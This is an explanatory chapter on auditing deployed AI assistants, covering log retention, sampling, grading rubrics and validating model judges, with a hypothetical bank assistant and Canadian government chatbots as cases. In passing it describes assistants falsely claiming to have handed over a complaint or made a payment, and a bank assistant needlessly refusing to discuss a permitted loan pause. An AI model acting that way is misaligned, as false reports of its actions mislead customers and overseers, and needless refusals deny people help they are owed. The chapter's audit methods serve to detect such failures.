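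### Checking what an application tells people about itself

An assistant can write "I've passed your complaint to a colleague" when no colleague has received anything. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a way to check such statements. Ikeda and Ishikawa tried it on their own companion chatbot, Lita, which ran for about a month in the Slack workspace of nine of their colleagues. They compared what Lita's texts claimed about the chatbot with the users' ratings, the source code, and the logs of everything the software had written to memory.

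Lita had three kinds of long-term memory: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and notes about how Lita itself was changing. The software saved 253 facts and kept them all. For the habits and the notes about itself, it was supposed to raise its confidence in an old entry when a new one resembled it, but all 586 of these entries kept their starting confidence of 0.3. The software checked for resemblance by looking for three words in common, and it used spaces to separate words, but the Japanese entries had no spaces. It also discarded 73.6% of its observations about users' habits because each user's store had room for only a few.

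The users could not see this. On average, they rated Lita's understanding of their interests exactly at the midpoint of the scale and its memory of earlier conversations somewhat higher. They were more sceptical that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations, and only one of the nine agreed that it was.

Ikeda and Ishikawa classify each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The claim to remember past conversations is supported. The records contradict the claim to have grown through the designed mechanism, but whether Lita changed in some other way is unresolved. The ratings come from nine colleagues who answered an anonymous questionnaire, so nobody can match a person's rating with that person's log. The code and the logs establish the fault in the memory independently of the ratings.

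The bank's auditor can use the same method to check the assistant's statements about hand-overs and payments. Whenever the assistant announces a hand-over, the contact centre's own records should show one. If the relevant records are missing, the auditor should likewise mark the conversation "unresolved" rather than count it as a pass.

### Retention

If the auditor arrives on 15 July and the software deletes conversations after 60 days, all conversations from before 16 May are gone. The auditor could still examine the model introduced on 18 May, but would have only two days of conversations with the old one.

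Different parts of an application often have different retention periods. The bank might keep conversations for a year while its document store overwrites old fee schedules and its supplier deletes records after 30 days. A log entry that names the "fee schedule of 1 January" is little use if nobody kept the schedule. The auditor therefore picks some of the oldest conversations that the bank's policy requires it to keep, and asks staff to produce them with everything they refer to. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover the AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. The auditor also looks for records that the bank should already have deleted.

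### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The recorded events must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. An auditor therefore can't take the log fields for a chat assistant from the Act.

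Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Under Article 21, providers must also give the authorities access to these logs on reasoned request. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments, which postponed these duties, did not change the retention wording.

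The bank's assistant isn't high-risk, so these duties don't bind it. Keeping logs for six months would be enough for an audit that starts soon after each quarter ends, but too short for a customer who discovers a year later that the assistant gave the wrong deadline for a complaint.

Two technical standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European EN 18229-1, should eventually supply more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither was final. The international draft covers routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. Under the draft, the log should show how severe an error was, whether the system tried again, whether anyone told the user, and how the problem was escalated. A bank could adopt these fields before the standard is final.

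### Privacy

The bank's log contains details of customers' debts, illnesses and family troubles, often in their own words. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore includes a retention and deletion policy, limited to necessary records, among its record-keeping checks. The bank would struggle to justify keeping every conversation for ten years in case an auditor asked for it, but if it deleted them all overnight, it couldn't show what the assistant had told anyone.

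One compromise is redaction, in which software replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders. The software can miss a misspelled name, or it can remove too much. If it masks every number, the auditor can no longer check a fee. Using the same placeholder for a payee every time preserves more of the evidence, because the auditor can still see that a customer sent 900 euros three times to one person.

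Restricted access keeps the full text but lets few people read it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting fingerprints and redacted summaries in the general log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter controls. They also suggest making access itself auditable. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and can disclose single events. An auditor could then read 400 hardship conversations without receiving the other 199,600. But the bank still holds all 200,000, so a thief who obtained the keys could read them.

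The bank can also delete the full text of most conversations early, perhaps after 90 days, and keep a random 2% for two years, along with any conversation that a customer has disputed. The random sample would contain 4,000 conversations a quarter, but only about 40 of them would involve complaints or hardship. Even if all 40 were faultless, the auditor couldn't rule out a failure rate of 7%, well above the 1% that the bank's criterion allows. The bank would have to keep a much larger share of these conversations, which are also the most sensitive. Software should choose the sample at random before anyone has judged the answers, since a product team choosing for itself might keep the conversations that make its product look good.

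Deletion can also break a hash chain. If the chain includes the full text of each conversation, removing one at a customer's request looks like tampering. The bank can avoid this by chaining only the fingerprints of the texts. It can then delete a text but keep its fingerprint, with a note of who deleted the text, when and why. The bank's lawyers would still have to decide whether the fingerprint counts as personal data.

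## Drawing a sample of conversations

In 2025, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada put six tax questions to Charlie, a rule-based chatbot on the Canada Revenue Agency's website. Charlie answered two correctly, while other public AI tools answered five of the six correctly (*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, 2025). *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) quoted an opposition politician who treated Charlie's score as a general accuracy rate and called 33% unsatisfactory.

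That November the agency upgraded Charlie to a version based on generative AI, which had been about 90% accurate in tests before its release. When asked how well it was answering real taxpayers, the agency said it couldn't determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing all the transcripts. An exact count does require that, but a random sample of a few hundred transcripts would give a usable estimate.

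The Canada Revenue Agency's new chatbot answered more than 657,000 questions in over 445,000 sessions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). Suppose reviewers draw 400 of these questions at random and find that the chatbot answered 360 correctly. The estimated accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. (If reviewers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.) The total number of questions hardly affects the width of the interval, which depends almost entirely on the sample size. At ten minutes a question, the review would take one person about two weeks. The agency's staff reviewed more than 132,000 telephone calls in 2024–25, so they could surely find time for this review.

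### What six questions can prove

If the six questions put to Charlie had been drawn at random from what taxpayers ask, two correct answers would give a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 4% to 78%. A chatbot that is right 78% of the time would still get two or fewer out of six right in about one test in forty. The other AI tools' score of five out of six would give an interval of 36% to 99.6%. The intervals overlap so much that the test can't establish which was more accurate.

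A larger test of one such tool had a much worse result. In CSPS's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a talk published by the Canadian government's training school, a product manager reported that ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of questions that people often ask on the government's website. The questions were different and the version of ChatGPT may have been too, so this doesn't contradict the auditors' five out of six (83%). Both scores are well inside the interval.

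The auditors also chose their questions by topic rather than at random, with two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Auditor General Karen Hogan later told a parliamentary committee that Charlie struggled with business questions because it contained only general information on personal income tax (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). If few users asked about business taxes, the test made Charlie look worse than it was in daily use. One wrong answer was enough to show that Charlie had gaps, but six questions were far too few to show how often taxpayers encountered those gaps.

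### The unit, the frame and the period

The unit is what the auditor counts, such as answers, conversations or customers. Suppose each conversation with the bank's assistant contains three answers, and 2% of all answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, 5.9% of conversations contain at least one (1 − 0.98³). If a conversation's answers are always either all right or all wrong, the figure is 2%. An error rate is therefore ambiguous unless the report names the unit.

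The bank's criteria are based on the number of conversations, so the auditor samples conversations and reads each in full. Sampling customers would be better if the bank wanted to know how many people it had misled, because a customer who returns six times about the same debt is listed six times in a list of conversations.

The sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws, should contain every conversation exactly once. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the tax agency's records of chats between taxpayers and staff. It found 635,684 codes for how a chat ended but only 613,056 chats. Staff had closed some chats without a code and given others several. Sampling from the codes would have given some chats more than one chance of selection and others none.

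A sampling frame can also leave out the people with the worst experience. The Canada Revenue Agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the surveys covered less than 2% of answered calls and nobody who had failed to reach an agent. The exclusion is the larger fault, since about 22 million calls that year never reached an agent. The small percentage isn't a problem in itself, because even 1% of the ten million answered calls would be 100,000.

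At the bank, the frame is the log's list of conversations, which lacks those lost on two mornings in May.

The auditor's conclusion also applies only to the period sampled, so a sample from June supports a statement only about June. A random sample from all three months estimates the failure rate for the whole quarter. To estimate a rate for each version of the model, the auditor needs enough conversations from both before and after the switch on 18 May.

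The auditor can number the conversations and let a computer pick at random, recording the starting value of the random number generator so that somebody else can reproduce the sample. The auditor should do this personally, because if the product team supplies "300 typical conversations", no formula can correct for how the team chose them.

### Random or targeted selection

Auditors often have good reason to look where they expect trouble. The method of selection determines what they can conclude afterwards:

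| Selection | What it is good for | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole frame | Estimating the overall failure rate | A rate for the period, with an interval |
| Random, within separate groups | Learning about small but important groups | A rate for each group and, after weighting, for the whole |
| Targeted at risk, such as large payments or filter alerts | Finding serious faults quickly | That the faults exist; no rate for the other conversations |
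| Complaints | Finding harm that customers noticed | That at least this many failures occurred |

*CARE* (2026) describes a targeted system in a live customer-service agent. An outside model screens the agent's conversations and sends suspicious ones for closer analysis and review. According to the paper, the choice of cases "shapes what the system can conclude". If such a system flagged 500 of the bank's conversations and reviewers confirmed failures in 200, the failure rate among flagged conversations would be 40%. To find out what the screening misses, the auditor also has to read a random sample of the 199,500 unflagged conversations.

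Complaints have the same limitation, and they also miss customers who don't know the assistant made a mistake. A customer who receives the wrong deadline for a hardship application may never find out that the assistant was to blame. If 40 customers complain and 30 are right, the assistant failed at least 30 times, but its failure rate is neither 30 out of 40 nor 30 out of 200,000. Those 30 complaints are still worth reading because each leads to a fault that the bank can repair. TIGTA listed 29 inadequate responses from the tax agency's automated chatbot and 44 keywords or questions that it failed to recognise or answer sufficiently. The agency began fixing them without knowing how many taxpayers had been affected.

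The way conversations are selected can determine the result of a comparison. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) began with five conversations by human sales agents and ten by an AI. Customers bought something in 60% of the human agents' conversations and none of the AI's. But the researchers had taken the human agents' conversations from completed transactions and chosen the AI's for high engagement. They warn that the gap reflects this choice as much as any difference in performance.

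For the next stage, they drew 60 conversations at random within groups from a pool of 59,316. All were conversations held by humans. Of the 60, 25 (42%) had led to a confirmed purchase, compared with about 0.5% of the pool. The sample suited their purpose of comparing conversations that ended in a sale with those that didn't, but 42% overstates the normal success rate by a factor of almost 80.

The Canadian auditors assessed telephone answers both to their own questions and to the public's. When the auditors phoned with general questions on individual taxes, staff answered 17% correctly. In a representative sample of recorded calls, staff answered 50% of general enquiries on the same subject correctly. The auditors may have asked harder questions. But they sampled only 51 recorded calls in each subject area, and only about a fifth of all answered calls are general enquiries, so the 50% is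 probably based on about ten calls. Five correct answers out of ten give a confidence interval of 19% to 81%.

In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), its briefing for a parliamentary hearing, the Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but remarked that the auditors' 167 test calls were a small sample. This objection is weak. If about 50 of the calls concerned individual taxes, the confidence interval around the 17% accuracy rate runs from roughly 8% to 30%, and even 30% is very poor. The agency could have made a better case by asking whether the questions resembled those of ordinary callers.

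### How many conversations to read

The simplest calculation applies when the auditor finds no failures at all. Let p be the share of conversations that fail. One randomly chosen conversation passes with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample so large that, if the failure rate were p or higher, a clean result would happen at most 5% of the time:

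(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient sample:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations needed, all without failure | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number of conversations to read. Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes about ten times as much reading, so sampling is impractical for very rare failures. A sample with no failures gives a one-sided limit on the rate, because the lower end can only be zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also reports one-sided limits for failure counts of zero, and two-sided intervals for nonzero counts.

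The formula assumes a very large population. The bank had only 2,000 conversations about complaints and hardship, so a sample of about 280 with no failures would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

Auditors commonly sample 25 items when they test controls. Solving the formula for p shows that 25 clean conversations rule out only failure rates above 11% (1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113). An auditor who checked 25 of the bank's 1,200 large payments at random would have had a 46% chance of missing all 36 that went out without approval.

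A sample of 25 is easier to defend when conventional software carries out the control the same way every time, especially if the auditor has also inspected the settings. A language model may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, so a few correct answers are weaker evidence about the rest.

If one conversation in the sample of 299 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with one failure, the auditor would have needed 473 conversations. Reading a few more conversations whenever the result disappoints, and stopping as soon as it looks acceptable, makes a pass too easy because each extension is another chance to pass by luck. The auditor should therefore write down the sample size, and any rule for extending it, before reading the first conversation.

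Software can check some criteria in every conversation, without a sample. The bank allows a failure in at most 0.1% of conversations that move money, and an auditor would have to read nearly 3,000 of them to confirm this. Software can instead compare the amounts and payees in all 18,000 with the payment system's records. The auditor would then read a smaller sample to catch what the software can't, such as a reply that gives the right amount but wrongly implies that the money has arrived.

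### A stratified sample of the bank's assistant

If the auditor drew 800 conversations at random from all 200,000, about eight would concern complaints or hardship. Even if all eight were faultless, the failure rate among all complaint and hardship conversations could be as high as 31%. The auditor therefore divides the frame into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each one. Every conversation must belong to exactly one stratum, so a conversation in which a customer asks about an overdraft fee and then sends 1,200 euros counts only as moving money.

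The auditor draws 300 routine conversations, 300 that move money and 200 about complaints or hardship, and finds 3, 12 and 20 failures:

| Stratum | Conversations in the quarter | Sample | Failures | Failure rate, with 95% interval | Estimated failures in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 180,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% (0.2% to 2.9%) | 1,800 |
| Moving money | 18,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% (2.1% to 6.9%) | 720 |
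| Complaints and hardship | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% (6.2% to 15.0%) | 200 |
| All | 200,000 | 800 | 35 | 1.36%, weighted | 2,720 |

To get the overall rate, the auditor multiplies each stratum's rate by its share of all conversations and adds up the results:

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 4% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.36%

Pooling the samples would give a failure rate of 4.4% (35 failures in 800 conversations), which is more than three times too high. The hardship conversations make up a quarter of the sample but only 1% of the traffic, so pooling gives them 25 times their proper weight.

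The weighted rate has an interval too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the formula for its variance:

variance = Σ W² × (1 − n/N) × S²/n

Here W is a stratum's share of all conversations, N is its size, n is the number sampled from it, and S² is the variance of the results within it, which for passes and failures is close to p(1 − p). The square root of the sum is the standard error. At the bank it is 0.53 percentage points, and an interval of about twice that on either side of 1.36% runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.4%. This approximation is rather rough because the largest stratum has only three failures. The routine conversations contribute about 96% of the variance, so reading another 200 hardship conversations would hardly make the overall estimate more precise.

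Choi and colleagues show how much the allocation can matter. They took thousands of exam questions that a model had already answered, grouped them into strata by the model's stated confidence, and repeatedly drew samples to compare the estimates with the model's known accuracy. With 200 graded answers, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each stratum and 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to its size. Equal numbers did worse because the strata differed greatly in size, so too many of the graded answers came from the tiny ones.

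By that logic the auditor should take 720 routine conversations, 72 that move money and 8 about hardship, which would narrow the overall interval from about ±1.0 to ±0.8 points. But the bank has separate criteria for payments and hardship, and eight conversations are too few to judge the hardship criterion, so the uneven allocation is worth the slightly wider interval. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that when a language model grades the conversations first, people can review fewer of them in the strata where the model's grades predict human grades well.

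When the auditor compares the results with the bank's criteria, the strata matter more than the total, which looks acceptable at 1.36%. The assistant fails both criteria, even at the lower end of each interval. For payments, the lower end is 2.1%, about twenty times the permitted 0.1%, and for hardship it is six times the permitted 1%.

The result for prices is less clear. The criterion allows failures in at most 2% of the routine conversations in which the assistant quotes a price, and it quoted one in only 100 of the 300 sampled. All three failures were among those 100, so the failure rate is 3%, with an interval of 0.6% to 8.5%. Because the interval includes 2%, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant met the criterion. If the true rate is 3%, the auditor would need about 1,100 conversations with prices to get an interval that excludes 2%. The auditor can read more of these conversations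 or report that the evidence was inconclusive.

The auditor can combine the bank's strata because each sample is random and the size of each stratum is known. Otherwise, researchers have to keep the samples separate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a study of long-running real conversations, uses one sample drawn in proportion to traffic and another that contains only messages whose answers depend on something said much earlier. The proportional sample had 40 such messages, or 3.4% of the total. The second sample added 364, enough for useful comparisons, but the researchers use only the proportional sample to calculate rates for the traffic as a whole.

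### When failures come in clusters

All three pricing failures in the sample quote the old overdraft fee from the fee schedule that nobody replaced, so replacing that one document would correct them all. The estimate of 1,800 routine failures is still sound, because the auditor drew the conversations individually and at random from the whole quarter. But the 1% rate is a poor forecast, because the failures share a single cause. Next quarter the rate could fall almost to zero with the new schedule in place, or it could rise if the bank forgets to replace a document that ten times as many customers ask about.

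Clustering is a bigger problem when the auditor selects conversations in blocks. Suppose a faulty document gives customers in hardship the wrong deadline for two weeks of the 13-week quarter, and a third of them ask about it. About 5% of the quarter's hardship conversations are then wrong. An auditor who picks two weeks at random and reads 100 conversations from each has a 71% chance of choosing two weeks without the fault (11/13 × 10/12). If the auditor instead draws 200 conversations at random from the whole quarter, the chance of missing the fault is less than 1 in 10,000.

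The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside a conversation. If the assistant misunderstands a customer's first message, its next two answers will probably be wrong as well. Statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers taken from each conversation, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those answers are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different conversations, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Suppose the auditor grades 300 answers, three from each of 100 conversations, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 2, so the 300 answers give only as much information as 150 independent ones. An interval calculated as if all 300 were independent would be too narrow. The Canadian auditors' results have the same problem, because they asked staff up to five questions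 in a single test call, and one poorly trained employee could get all five wrong.

### The AI Answers trials

AI Answers, another Canadian government chatbot, has been graded much more than Charlie. It draws its answers from government web pages, and the Canada.ca Experience Office tested it in three trials between June 2025 and January 2026. Visitors asked 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated about 30% of the answers. Accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third.

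These were real questions from the public, and there were enough of them. In the second trial, experts graded 994 of the answers to 2,866 questions. If they had picked those answers at random, the 95% figure would have a margin of error of only about one percentage point.

However, the office doesn't explain how the graders chose which answers to check, so the arithmetic guarantees very little. Choi and colleagues calculate the range of accuracy consistent with a partial audit when nothing is known about the unread answers, which could all be wrong or all be right. For the second trial, that range is 33% to 98%. The 33% isn't credible, but dismissing it depends on trusting that the graders chose sensibly, and a random draw would have made that trust unnecessary. Experts might have skipped questions they found obscure, and the chatbot may have done worse on those same questions.

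In the third trial, the participating departments graded at least 25% of the questions on their own subjects. If one department graded 25% and another 60%, the overall rate needs to be weighted, as at the bank. The published figures for the first trial are inconsistent. The Canada.ca Experience Office mentions an expert evaluation of 800 questions but elsewhere puts the graded share at 13%, which would be about 230. Only the smaller number fits the total of 30%. In the third trial, software produced 174 of the 1,155 evaluations by comparing answers with similar earlier ones.

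The sampling frame consists of people who accepted an invitation to try an AI tool. On some health pages, as few as 0.03% of visitors accepted. The chatbot's accuracy could differ once it serves everyone, including people who would have preferred to phone.

Both clustering problems also appeared in the trials. Answers to follow-up questions within a session were 2% more likely to contain errors, so an error rate per session would look worse than the published rate per question. Employment and Social Development Canada also discovered through the grading that its website had outdated instructions for submitting forms. Every visitor who asked about those forms could have received the same wrong answer, and an expert could have traced the error to the page by grading only one of those answers.

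## Judging the sampled conversations

The auditor found 35 failures in the 800 sampled conversations, a count that depends on a separate judgment of each conversation. Some judgments were easy, such as whether the overdraft fee is 12 euros. Others were harder, such as how much the assistant should have said or whether it was right to refuse. If reviewers settle the harder questions by instinct, the failure rate depends on who reads which conversation.

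### The rubric

A rubric is a set of written grading instructions. It turns each criterion into a question that a reviewer can answer with pass or fail, and names the source of truth, meaning the record or person that settles the answer. The rubric for the bank's assistant could be this short:

| Question | Source of truth | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does every quoted price match the schedule and include all charges the customer would pay? | The fee schedule in force that day | Medium, or high if the customer paid more than the quoted price |
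| Do the amount, payee and status match? | The payment system's record at that moment | High |
| Are the deadlines, rights and help correct, with nothing missing that applies to the facts the customer gave? | Dated copies of the bank's rules, and a specialist if the rules need interpreting | High |

A high-severity failure can deprive the customer of money or a right, so the reviewer reports it to the bank the same day. A conversation with two failures counts once, at the higher severity. Reviewers don't average the answers into a quality score, because an average can hide a serious mistake. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), a report on a Singapore pilot that tested 17 applications, gives the example of a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps, which might still score highly if all facts are weighted equally.

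Auditors must judge answers against the actual facts, even if the assistant had no way of knowing them. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a rubric that covers only information the agent could see. That is fair to the model, but it would let the bank's application pass even if it gave the old overdraft fee.

If the source of truth doesn't settle a case, the reviewer marks it "unclear" and writes down why. A senior reviewer or specialist then decides, adds the decision to the rubric, and has someone recheck earlier conversations involving the same issue. If 20 of the 200 hardship conversations failed and six remained unclear, the auditor would report a failure rate between 10% and 13%.

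Gaps in the rules can cause much of the disagreement between reviewers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The humans agreed with each other much less than the models did. The difference came mainly from three answers on a point the regulations didn't cover. Without those three, agreement was similar, at 0.73 for the humans and 0.79 for the models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

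### Three difficult conversations

A customer writes that the bank has rejected her complaint and asks where she can take it. The assistant correctly names the financial ombudsman but doesn't mention that she has six months to apply. The answer is accurate but fails, with high severity, because the deadline applies to the situation she described and she could lose her right to a review by missing it. If she had only asked what an ombudsman is, the same answer would pass.

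Another customer asks in May what a replacement card costs. The assistant takes the price, 8 euros, from the January fee schedule, which the bank replaced in April. The price in the new schedule is also 8 euros, so the conversation passes, because the criterion is whether the assistant quoted the right price. The reviewer also checks the assistant's source, which the chat doesn't show, and records the outdated schedule as evidence for a separate finding on how the bank maintains its documents. The auditor then checks which other answers came from that schedule.

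A third customer has lost his job and asks to pause his loan payments. The assistant politely replies that it can't discuss personal financial situations, although the bank's rules allow a three-month pause in his case. The conversation fails with high severity because the assistant left out help that applied to him, an omission that a reviewer looking only for false statements would miss.

If the assistant needlessly refused to explain how to order a cheque book, the reviewer would only note it, because the refusal would fall outside the bank's three criteria. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from the Singapore government, includes tests of whether an application is too conservative. Such tests matter because a bank can easily reduce wrong answers by making its assistant refuse more often.

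### Double reading and Cohen's kappa

To learn whether the rubric works, two reviewers grade the same conversations without seeing each other's grades. Suppose they both read all 200 conversations about complaints and hardship:

| | Second reviewer: fail | Second reviewer: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: fail | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| First reviewer: pass | 5 | 173 | 178 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

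They agree on 188 conversations, or 94%. But most conversations pass, so two people who graded at random would agree often too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reviewer fails 11% of the conversations and the second fails 10%. By chance, both would fail 1.1% (0.11 × 0.10) and both would pass 80.1% (0.89 × 0.90), so they would agree on 81.2%. They actually agree on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement.

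A senior reviewer then settles the 12 disputed conversations and judges five of them to be failures. With the 15 undisputed failures, that makes the 20 in the auditor's results. The disputes also help improve the rubric. If most of them concern missing deadlines, the rubric probably needs a clearer rule about deadlines.

Kappa can look alarmingly low when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each fail three of the 300 routine conversations, but only one of those conversations is failed by both. They agree on 98.7% of the conversations, but kappa is 0.33. The auditor should therefore publish the table of the reviewers' verdicts as well as the kappa.

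Even trained people disagree when a rubric asks for something hard to count. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three annotators score 242 retail and telecom conversations, with a fourth, senior annotator to settle serious disagreements. When the three counted the turns a voice agent needed to recover from an error, they averaged 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 in one group of telecom conversations.

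### Why auditors use model judges

One person would need about ten years to read all 200,000 conversations at five minutes each. Singh and colleagues' annotators needed 24 to 36 minutes per case because they compared voice and text versions with the ideal conversation and traced each error. A model judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, can process the whole quarter's conversations in far less time. According to AI Verify Foundation, almost every tester in the Singapore pilot used a model judge, and most calibrated it with extensive human grading.

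The judge needs the same materials as a human reviewer: the rubric, the conversation, the log and the source of truth. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, the judge also receives the results of a conventional program that checks which tools the agent used, where these are available. The judge must flag any agent that claims to have done something without a successful tool call. At the bank, this rule would catch a reply that announces a payment the assistant never prepared.

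### How model judges go wrong

Model judges can be too lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a document-based assistant that answers students' questions about policy, GPT-5.4 scored the answers' correctness at 1.44 out of 2 on average, while people gave them 1.24. Agreement between the model and people (kappa) was only 0.14 for correctness, against 0.40 for whether the answers followed the retrieved documents. The model had those documents, but they help much less with judging correctness if they are incomplete or out of date.

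*BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, also found its judge slightly lenient and called this preferable for a benchmark that ranks models. An auditor should prefer a judge that is too strict, because people can review a false alarm but will never see a failure that the judge passed. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges were stricter than human experts about whether research plans met a rubric.

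Some judges favour longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments and found almost no relation between length and verdict. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) included pairs in which one answer had been artificially lengthened. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the 21 judges in the first study, so the result seems to depend on the test. The bank's auditor can test a judge for length bias by adding polite filler to answers that failed and seeing whether the judge now passes them.

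The order of two answers can affect how a judge compares them. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge in Norman and colleagues' study but also one of the most consistent, with a self-agreement of 0.99 when it graded the same items again. Order matters less when the judge grades one conversation at a time, as at the bank, but the result still shows that repeatable verdicts are not necessarily correct.

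A judge might also favour answers from its own model family. PwC's Leigh Bates lists this risk in the AI Verify Foundation's report but says PwC hasn't observed it in its own assessments, and *Judging the Judges* found that the bias varied by model. Using a judge from another company is a simple precaution, though the judge may still make some of the same errors as the model it is judging.

### Validating a judge

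Before relying on a judge, the auditor has people grade a random sample of the bank's conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares their grades with those verdicts. None of these conversations may appear as examples in the judge's instructions. A judge's results on other tasks are a poor substitute for this comparison. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one benchmark and about twentieth on another.

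An auditor can compare the judge's agreement with people to the agreement between two people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people labelled whether models' replies violated a rubric. Kappa was 0.76 between two people and 0.71 between a person and the judge, so the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The gap was larger in *BLUEX v2*, with 0.82 between two reviewers but 0.69 and 0.64 between the judge and each of them.

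The auditor should validate the LLM judge's scores on each criterion separately. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used the majority vote of three LLM judges to assess replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority vote's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. The panel did no better than its best single judge, which reached 0.75. Singh and colleagues found that human and model scores nearly matched on how efficiently telecom conversations ran, but on two safety measures the human scores were three to six times as high.

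Simple grades make agreement easier. On 60 replies in *NC-Bench* (2026), two judges' kappas with a human annotator were 0.75 and 0.82 for detailed labels, and 0.90 for pass or fail.

Raw agreement percentages can mislead. In a study by Choi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 81%, because GPT-5.5 was right that often. Norman and colleagues recommend kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as the main figure because agreement percentages exceeded it by 34 to 41 points on one benchmark. The correction explains only part of that gap. With the one-third chance agreement they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their percentages leave out cases that people had graded as ties, which probably explains part of the difference.

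For an audit, the share of true failures the judge catches and the share of good conversations it wrongly flags are together more informative than any single score. The auditor keeps the judge's model version and instructions fixed, and validates the judge again if either changes.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the judge reads all 18,000 conversations that move money and flags 6% of them, or 1,080. Validation has shown that it catches 80% of true failures and wrongly flags 3% of good conversations. If p is the true failure rate, the flags must add up as follows:

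0.06 = 0.80 × p + 0.03 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 3.9%

That is about 700 failures, of which the judge caught about 560 and missed 140. Its other 520 flags were false alarms. The result is close to the 4% that people found in their sample of 300.

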